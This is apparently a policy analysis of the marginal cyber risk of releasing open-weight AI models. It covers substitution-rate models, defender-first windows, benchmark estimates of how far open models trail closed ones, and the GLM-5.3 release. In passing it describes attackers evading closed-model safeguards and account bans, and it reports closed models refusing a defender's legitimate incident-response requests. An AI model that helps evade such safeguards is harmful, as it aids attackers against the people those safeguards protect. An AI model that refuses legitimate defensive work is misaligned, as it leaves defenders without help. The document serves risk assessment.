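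If the laboratory publishes the weights instead, every group has the model immediately. At time t, this makes a difference only to a group that would otherwise still be waiting. So if q is how useful the model is to the group, the capability that release adds on average is:

q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

The table applies this formula after one year, with q set to 1 for everyone. The rates for sophisticated attackers and defenders are Commey's illustrative values, and opportunistic attackers have no way to get a substitute.

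| Group | λ | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers here because the attackers find substitutes faster, so they were more likely to have one already. The sophisticated attackers would gain more if the model were over e<sup>(0.95 − 0.70) × 1</sup>, or about 1.28, times as useful for attack as for defence.

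The break-even ratio also depends on how much time has passed since release. Commey's illustrative values for usefulness are 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders, a ratio of about 1.16. With these values, release helps the attackers more for roughly the first seven months and the defenders more after that. Two analysts who agreed on every rate could therefore disagree about who gains more if one looked at the first three months and the other at the first year.

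Capability is also different from harm, so Commey decides whether release is worthwhile by multiplying each group's gain by the harm or protection that a unit of capability produces. Commey then adds a penalty because nobody can recall released model weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of capability produces as much harm when sophisticated attackers gain it as protection when defenders do. If opportunistic attackers do a tenth as much harm per unit, the two sides are almost equal, at 0.49 units of harm and 0.50 of protection. If they do half as much, the harm rises to 0.89. The result therefore depends heavily on opportunistic attackers, the group about which the 2024 assessments had the least evidence.

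### Do unskilled attackers really gain the most?

Commey's figure for opportunistic attackers is probably too high for some kinds of attack, because rented ransomware and Metasploit are already substitutes.

Many novices may also be unable to do much with the model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that publishing AI research gives the most help to would-be misusers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. Experts gain little because they would make the discoveries anyway (a high λ), and beginners gain little because they can't use what they read (a low q).

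The open models of early 2024 were too weak to help beginners much, but q can change. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some exploit code takes very little expertise to use, which extends the zone to much less skilled attackers. An open model that carried out a whole attack from a vague request would do the same. Opportunistic attackers could then go from gaining almost nothing to gaining more than anyone else, even if substitutes were just as easy for them to find as before.

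Defenders, too, can have formal access to a model and still be unable to use it. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, commercial closed models refused requests that contained the attacker's real commands. The company finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Commey treats this case cautiously because nobody ran a controlled comparison. Still, it shows that a defender's λ should measure the wait for a model the defender can use in practice.

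### Whether to count other laboratories' releases

Commey's λ includes the chance that another laboratory publishes something comparable. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should leave this chance out. They wanted researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what difference one publication makes when others will publish anyway.

Whether other laboratories' releases are counted can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 0.75 of the sophisticated attackers' rate of 0.95 comes from those releases and the remaining 0.20 from theft and other routes (an invented split). If all of these sources are counted, release adds 0.39 after one year. If the other releases are left out, it adds e<sup>−0.20</sup>, or 0.82, so the same release looks about twice as helpful to attackers. Ten laboratories that each counted the other nine's releases could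 all conclude that their own made little difference.

Which rate to use depends on who is deciding. A single company can't control its rivals, so it should count their releases when predicting the effect of its own. A government should count only the releases its rule can't prevent, so for a US rule, λ should exclude American releases but include Chinese ones. If an agreement covered every major developer, λ would include very few releases.

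### The point at which release becomes better than control

Commey also derives a threshold for how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a model, above which publishing it does more good than controlling it. In an invented example, these attackers would do 10 units of harm over the years if they had the model from today. All the other effects of release, including better defence, opportunistic misuse and the inability to recall the weights, add up to a net benefit of 5 units. Control is then better only if it prevents more than 5 of the 10 units of harm.

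Control prevents harm only until attackers find a substitute. Commey discounts later harm at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so harm a year from now counts about 30% less than harm today. Control then prevents a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of the harm, where λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. If they never find one, the share is 100%. At Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95, it is 27%, or 2.7 units, so publishing is better in this example.

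The general formula for the threshold is:

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the net loss from release, as a share of the harm at stake, if attackers could never find a substitute. In the example it is (10 − 5)/10, or 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.35. Release is better if the attackers' average wait for a substitute is shorter than about 2.9 years. If the other effects were worth 2 units instead of 5, θ would be 0.8 and the wait would have to be shorter than about nine months.

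There may be no threshold. If the other effects of release are harmful on balance, perhaps because of a wave of opportunistic attacks, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the other effects are worth more than 10 units, release is better even if those attackers never find a substitute. So anyone who defends a release on the grounds that sophisticated attackers can get the same thing elsewhere also needs to show that its other effects are positive on balance.

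### The chance that a defender-first window works

Commey counts a defender-first window as an exclusive head start only if the defenders put protection in place before two other things happen: the attackers find a substitute, and the laboratory publishes the model. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

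The fraction at the start is the defenders' chance of beating the attackers if there were no time limit. The part in brackets lowers that chance because the window ends.

In Commey's failing case, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection (μ = 0.5), and attackers take three months to find a substitute (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds only about 11% of the time. Extending it barely helps, because even an unlimited window would succeed only one time in nine. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95, so the formula gives about 70% for a one-year window and 42% for a three-month one.

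The formula treats all defenders as one, though a large software company might deploy in weeks while a small clinic takes years. It also ignores fixes that fail and recipients who leak the model. The length of a window is therefore poor evidence of its value. Results are better evidence. Mosk, for example, found that the share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds at firms with early access to Mythos Preview.

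Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make a stronger case for giving defenders early access. In their game, a laboratory chooses when an attacker and a defender each get a new model, and the two then race to exploit or patch the same flaws. The defender has more steps to complete because it has to test a patch and wait for users to install it. When both sides moved from GPT-4o's abilities to Mythos Preview's at the same time, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. The best policy for releasing Mythos Preview was to give defenders about 168 days alone with the model, which brought the frequency back down to 0.27. Giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 80–95% of their trials, depending on the models compared.

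These figures are uncertain, partly because Landolt and colleagues got the two sides' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from published tests. Their model also assumes that the attacker waits for the laboratory's release and never finds a substitute independently, whereas Commey's attackers can. At Commey's illustrative rate, sophisticated attackers would have about a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days. The case for giving defenders a head start seems sound to me only in the weaker form that a short one helps if they use it well, and the 168-day figure is much less certain.

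### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Commey treats a model's usefulness to each side as given. Earlier work helps to explain why it might change as models improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, considered an attacker and a defender who search the same software. If it contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that only the attacker knows about is:

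A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides always find the same number. If each finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. When each side finds only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, but as the tools improve, the defender eventually finds nearly everything the attacker does.

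This calculation casts doubt on the 2024 assumption that the offence-defence balance would stay roughly stable as models improved, because the balance changes even though both sides always have equally good tools. It also makes past experience with fuzzers a less reliable guide, since a stronger tool could move both sides to a different part of the curve. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most software, so it is hard to say which part we are on, though Google's record number of Chrome fixes in 2026 suggests that earlier searches had missed many flaws.

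Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous. In the long run, they expected it to benefit defenders if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

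The calculation makes two other assumptions that favour the defender, that no new flaws appear and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. Faghani (2026) drops both in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, where new code keeps adding flaws and each organisation can repair only so many at a time. If discovery runs faster than repair, a backlog builds up, staff get worse at picking out the urgent cases, and risk rises. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, and concludes that defenders have to speed up both to stay ahead of a growing number of attackers. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that speeding up attackers and defenders equally can increase the rate of successful exploits.

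The later gain for defenders also depends on their effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. In the example with ten flaws, an attacker who finds five can use 2.5 of them on average if the defender also finds five, but all five if the defender doesn't look.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that some weaknesses are much easier to fix than others. They think publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because a patch can remove a flaw completely and automatic updates can distribute the patch. They are more pessimistic about much AI misuse, which tends to exploit ordinary social habits. People recognise a colleague by voice, for instance, and no software update can change that. An open model that finds flaws therefore offers defenders more than one that clones voices, at least where they can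 install the patches.

### The simulation

Commey also uses a simulation to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The simulation adds benefits such as privacy and competition, and makes one large gap between attackers and defenders more harmful than several small ones.

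With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Each policy was best somewhere:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
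|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so it would be a mistake to read them as probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, nearly the same as safeguarded release at 33.4%. An analyst who wanted to recommend or dismiss controlled access could make either case look much stronger just by changing the ranges.

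The case for controlled access depended more on the number of new, unskilled attackers than on how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases at the lowest level of opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% at the highest. By comparison, it was best in 25.3% of cases when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they were fastest. Substitutes have nevertheless received much more attention in the debate.

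The simulation may overstate the benefits of controlled access, however. It assumes that control reduces opportunistic misuse to 4% of what it would be under minimally restricted release, and this figure is not among the thirteen inputs that Commey varied. The NTIA wrote in 2024 that there was little technical understanding of how different safeguards compare in effectiveness, though it thought those on closed models might prove to add significant protection. For vulnerability discovery, 4% seems very optimistic, given Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about monitoring.

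### Limits of the model

Commey estimated none of the parameters from data. The unmeasured quantities include how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers could act only because of a public release. These are difficult to measure, and attackers have good reason to hide the relevant information.

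Access in the model is all or nothing, but real substitutes, such as fuzzers, are often partial. Anyone using the formula would therefore need separate rates for discovery, exploitation and malware.

In the baseline, everyone can also use a published model immediately. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its open-weight model Kimi K3, so many people who download it can't run it. When Commey added delays between release and use to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated attackers.

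The constant rate is also a simplification, because substitutes tend to arrive on particular days. If a rival published an equivalent model six months later, the original release would give both groups its full benefit until then and nothing extra afterward. The added benefit at one year would therefore be zero, whereas the formula gives 0.39 and 0.50.

A rival's release would also reach attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey treats their waiting times as independent. This doesn't affect the formula, which calculates the capability that release adds for each group separately. But the simulation depends on how often only one side has a model, which it probably overestimates.

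### What would overturn the low estimate

In this model, the 2024 assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools supports a low estimate of marginal risk only if defenders stay ahead after a release. The better their access was before the release, the more they can lose from it. For example, suppose defenders can easily get strong closed models (λ = 1.5) and sophisticated attackers mostly can't (λ = 0.2). If the released model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.82 to the attackers after one year and only 0.22 to the defenders.

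The table covers the three assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated, along with two on which their argument also relies.

| 2024 assumption | Quantity in Commey's model | Observation that would reverse the low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep better access to the best tools | λ for attackers and defenders, and q for defenders after release | An open model gives attackers an ability they had no other way to get, while most defenders already had it through closed models |
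| Defenders invest in using the tools | The deployment rate μ, and the number of defenders who take part | Attackers put a newly released model to use while most defenders are still not finding, fixing and installing updates any faster |
| The offence-defence balance does not change dramatically | Usefulness to attackers divided by usefulness to defenders | The ratio rises above break-even, about 1.28 at one year with the illustrative rates, for example because exploits arrive much faster but updates do not |
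| Attackers already have adequate substitutes (implied) | λ and q for opportunistic attackers | People with no working alternative begin to carry out serious attacks with an open model |
| Monitoring of closed models stops little misuse (implied) | Opportunistic misuse that remains under controlled access | Attackers who lose their accounts stop, and start again when a comparable open model comes out |

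## How far open models trail closed ones

Commey had no data on how long attackers wait for a substitute, but several groups have estimated the release lag between closed and open-weight models, which is easier to measure. Most estimates published in 2026 put the lag for cyber skills at four to seven months.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, and 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, while 8 need an expert.

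The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. At all four levels it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", was an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

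AISI estimated from these results that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further on the network test, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the strongest closed models even when it was new. The range therefore describes the best open model on each test, and the second-best can be further behind.

In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but that range overlaps with the 2026 one, which is based on only two open models.

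AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The network has no defenders or security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them. It also cautions that the network result does not predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

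At advertised prices, the open models were much cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may vary. The difference won't matter to a gang that expects a $2 million ransom, but it might to one that wants to try a thousand small firms. One run against each would cost $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with V4-Pro, if the weaker model is good enough for the job.

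### Epoch AI's estimate and the Kimi K3 evaluation

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a slightly longer estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models on an index of cyber skills. The top open model, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI originally built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits.

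A third set of results, which gives no lag in months, comes from July 2026, when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. They used the same simulated network and a public benchmark called ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model starts with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for completing earlier stages. The last stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average score of the top US models.

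| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs that completed the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but a long way behind the leaders. It completed one of its ten runs, from which UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once someone has directed it to do so and given it a way in. Its success rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

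### Why the estimates differ

AISI and Epoch AI tested different skills. Only 8 of AISI's 70 short tasks need an expert, while the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index emphasize exploit building, where closed models have improved most sharply. Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on that index. An open model that has caught up on routine work but not on difficult exploits will look further behind on Epoch AI's index than on AISI's tasks.

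*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. The best closed models may already score close to 100% on an old benchmark, and an open model can then match their scores without being nearly as good.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability and found Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open release. If open models were always two months behind at release and a new one came out every three months, the lag would climb from two months to five before dropping again, and would average three and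 a half.

AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates may differ mostly because they measure the lag from different dates. AISI compares release dates. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which seems to count back from October. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for more than a month, according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). If Epoch AI did count back from October, the lag at release was probably between five and six months, well inside AISI's range.

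The gap also depends on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each model uses. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured models by how long their tasks would take a person and found open models about 5.7 months behind over 291 tasks. Giving GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised the length of task it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's recent rate of progress, in which that length doubles every 5.7 months, this gain equals about ten months of progress. An attacker who uses five times as many tokens with an open model might therefore more than close the gap, if open models benefit from extra tokens in the same way. In AISI's study, a larger budget left the matches between open and closed models unchanged, presumably because both kinds of model received it.

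The software around a model, often called a harness, can also make up for a weaker model. It connects the model to tools and memory and keeps a long job on track. The policy group Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness with two commercially available models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to replicate findings of Mythos Preview.

Estimates of general ability tend to show a shorter lag than estimates of cyber skill, so they are a poor guide to the cyber lag. Epoch AI found that the best open models since January 2026 have lagged by an average of four months in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an extreme case because Moonshot took cyber-related data out of its training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Its 64-day lag is therefore very weak evidence about its hacking ability. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1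 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it may have kept some of Kimi K3's cyber skill.

| Estimate | What the tests measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks, by human working time | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
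| Barry, October 2026 | Index made up mostly of exploit building | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

### What a lag in months leaves out

The lag is the time between two release dates, but attackers care about other dates, such as the day they first get an exploit to work. After a release, they still have to obtain or rent hardware, set the model up and learn what it is good for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. That finding concerns general ability, but it suggests that someone who wants the complete privacy of running a model on a home computer may wait much longer than four to seven months.

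Attackers can also gain a capability before open models catch up. They may get around a closed model's safeguards on the day it is released. Developers also have their best models for some time before releasing them, as Raschka notes, so an outsider who stole one could have a more capable model than any available to the public.

Open models can also become more useful to criminals while the lag stays the same. On the Lyptus figures, the lag and the doubling time are both 5.7 months, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. When the closed models can handle three-hour tasks, the open ones can handle 90-minute tasks. If the closed models reach 24 hours and the lag stays the same, the open ones will reach 12. A model that can work through a 12-hour intrusion is far more useful to a criminal than one limited to 90-minute tasks.

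### One lag, two arguments

Some people take the short lag to mean that an open release adds little, because a closed model could do the same things a few months earlier. Others, including AISI, take it to mean that defenders have very little time. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within months, not years.

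Aspen Digital draws two compatible policy conclusions from the small gap between open and closed models. It argues that because open models from China perform almost as well as the best closed ones, restricting the closed models may do less and less good, and defenders need AI tools quickly.

The claim that an open release adds little risk and the claim that the lag behind closed models gives defenders time to prepare can't both hold at full strength, because they make opposite assumptions about whether attackers can use the closed model. If attackers can use it freely from its first day, an open equivalent adds little, but defenders never had time to prepare. If they can't, defenders have the months of the lag to prepare, and the open release ends that period.

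The truth is presumably in between, and it depends on how much misuse the closed model's provider prevents. Suppose 100 people want to use a closed model for attacks, and refusals and account bans stop 60 of them. An equally capable open model could let all 60 go ahead. If the provider stops only 5, the open model lets at most 5 more go ahead, even though the release lag is the same.

The Kimi K3 evaluation shows why a single lag can't describe the gap for every attacker. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Kimi K3 might therefore be more useful to a person who can't get past a US company's safeguards, even though it scored less than half as much as the US models. It would be less useful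 to a skilled group that can get past them.

Providers can also stop more or fewer people while the lag stays the same. Criminals preferred commercial models in early 2026, which suggests that providers were stopping few of them, but the safeguards were already getting harder to evade.

How much the lag helps defenders also depends on how quickly they install fixes. Whether the lag is four months or seven matters little to a hospital that takes more than a year to install one.

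### The comparison with earlier open models

The NTIA's third condition compares a new open model with those already published. Developers have made this comparison less carefully than one would expect, even in the best-known study of an open release.

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, the smaller of which later turned up in PromptLock. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become if a skilled and well-funded attacker adapted it for harm. This was sensible because testing only the released version can miss what other people will turn it into.

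For biological risks, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three existing open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model, but for cyber risks they compared it only with o3. On hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. They also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model completed any of them without hints.

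Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small, partly because of how it compared with existing open models. That comparison is missing for cyber risks. If gpt-oss was much better at hacking than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models of the time, it advanced the open frontier even though it was weaker than o3. Because o3 is a closed model whose provider can suspend accounts, gpt-oss could be weaker than o3 and still add to what attackers can do.

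The low absolute scores are a better reason for the verdict, because the differences between models hardly matter when all of them fail on easy networks. The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. They thought a well-resourced attacker might accept that many attempts when searching downloaded code in private, but that the risk of detection would probably deter such an attacker on a live system.

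This reassurance did not last long, perhaps because most of the failures in the study had little to do with hacking. The models misjudged time limits, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Developers were working hard to fix these weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network, although the two studies used different networks.

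### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any single clear jump. Williams and colleagues describe the same problem as a "boiling frog", and it gets worse when analysts report increases as percentages.

Suppose that each of ten releases adds 5% to the number of serious incidents just before it. The total grows by a factor of 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.63. A country that started with 100 incidents a year ends up with about 163, even though the correct figure in each of the ten assessments was 5%. The tenth release adds nearly 8 incidents, compared with 5 for the first, because it adds 5% to a larger number.

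The 63% figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. The example assumes that every release gives attackers something new. If the later models are near-copies of the first, they may add almost nothing, and the total stays close to 105. The example also leaves out any help the releases give defenders.

Using closed models as the baseline doesn't prevent the build-up, because closed models keep improving. When Moonshot announced the curbs on Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, as "absolute" suggests, a developer could follow this rule forever while releasing steadily more dangerous open models, each a few months behind another developer's best model.

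The same difficulty affects part of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), which the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. It scales a developer's precautions to the model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at parity needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only light measures. A model well below the frontier in 2028 may be far more capable than Mythos Preview but would still need only light measures. Z.ai makes the GLM models, so it benefits from a scale that requires less of developers a few months behind the frontier. The framework partly guards against this problem by also setting "red lines" that no release may cross, wherever the frontier is.

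### Fixed dates and other remedies

One remedy is to measure every release against the same fixed date, such as the end of 2023. If the limit in the example were a 10% rise since that date, the second release would exceed it, at 10.25%, although each release on its own added only 5%.

Critics can reply that this is unfair to the second developer, which exceeds the limit only because the first used up half of it. Blocking the second release prevents about 5 incidents, not 10. A fixed date also gets harder to use every year. Software, defences and criminal habits all changed between 2023 and 2026, so nobody can say with much confidence how many attacks there would have been without newer AI.

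Capability tests avoid some of that last problem, because a tester can give an old task to a new model. AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. Reusing tasks shows how much open models have improved since a given date, but not how much harm they have caused. Tasks also become less useful for comparing models once most models can solve them, so the tester has to keep adding harder ones and link the old scale to the new.

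Tse and colleagues propose a lighter remedy, in which developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities should change their threshold for release. This avoids blaming one release for the effects of all the others. But if developers find that the total risk is too high, they can change only the next release, not the ones already out. For those, Tse and colleagues can only suggest responses by the wider ecosystem.

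Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, thinks fears about open releases have been exaggerated. In early October 2026 Lambert argued that even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more cyber incidents, but risk would have accelerated without a step change. By the end of the month Lambert still largely held this view, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might understate how costly the adjustment would be. Even if the original claim is right, the worry about accumulation remains. The ten releases in the example produce a series of accelerations with no step change, and a release-by-release assessment would pass all of them.

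A fixed baseline is probably most useful to governments deciding how much to spend on defence. If open models can now do what only experts could do in 2023, hospitals and software maintainers need more help, no matter which release made the difference.

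## GLM-5.3 and the question of real harm

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. It released them at the end of the month, less than five months after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public. The open models that existed when Kapoor and colleagues and the NTIA wrote their assessments could do very little of this work, so GLM-5.3 is the strongest test so far of their conclusions.

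### The release

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that two universities and several Chinese security firms, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, tested the model with Z.ai.

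GLM-5.3 and the security researchers working with it found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of these as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). That is a lot of real flaws for a model that anyone can now download. But the count is Z.ai's own, and some of China's best security researchers helped, so it is a poor guide to what a beginner could find with the model.

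The two-week delay was a very short defender-first window. At the illustrative rates in Commey's baseline, a window that short has about a 9% chance of giving defenders an exclusive head start.

Z.ai also added safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that its systems screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that the model was trained to refuse malicious tasks. Critics told them that these safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Screening and monitoring are the weakest safeguards, since someone who runs the weights on a private server can leave them out. Z.ai responded that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few makers of closed models should not control them.

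### What the tests measured

Compared with closed models, GLM-5.3 did better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, just above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, the test of turning Chrome flaws into working attacks, it reported 54.4%. That was more than double GLM-5.2's score but below those of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. ExploitBench scores include credit for partial progress, so 54.4% does not mean GLM-5.3 completed more than half of the attacks.

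The US government's testers at CAISI published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. This is direct evidence on the NTIA's third condition, which concerns what a release adds to the weights already published. In July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, so the best open models had been improving quickly even before August. However, the NTIA's first condition depends on the gap between open and closed models, which a ranking among open models does not measure.

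CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has Z.ai on its Entity List, so a sceptic might want independent confirmation. Japan's AI Safety Institute provided some on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which published the team's own tests on 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The total is consistent with ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. If both models had 410 attempts, they succeeded about 12% and 14% of the time, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The figures are also compatible with Mythos Preview being ahead by about 6 percentage points, or more if a few flaws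 account for most of the successes.

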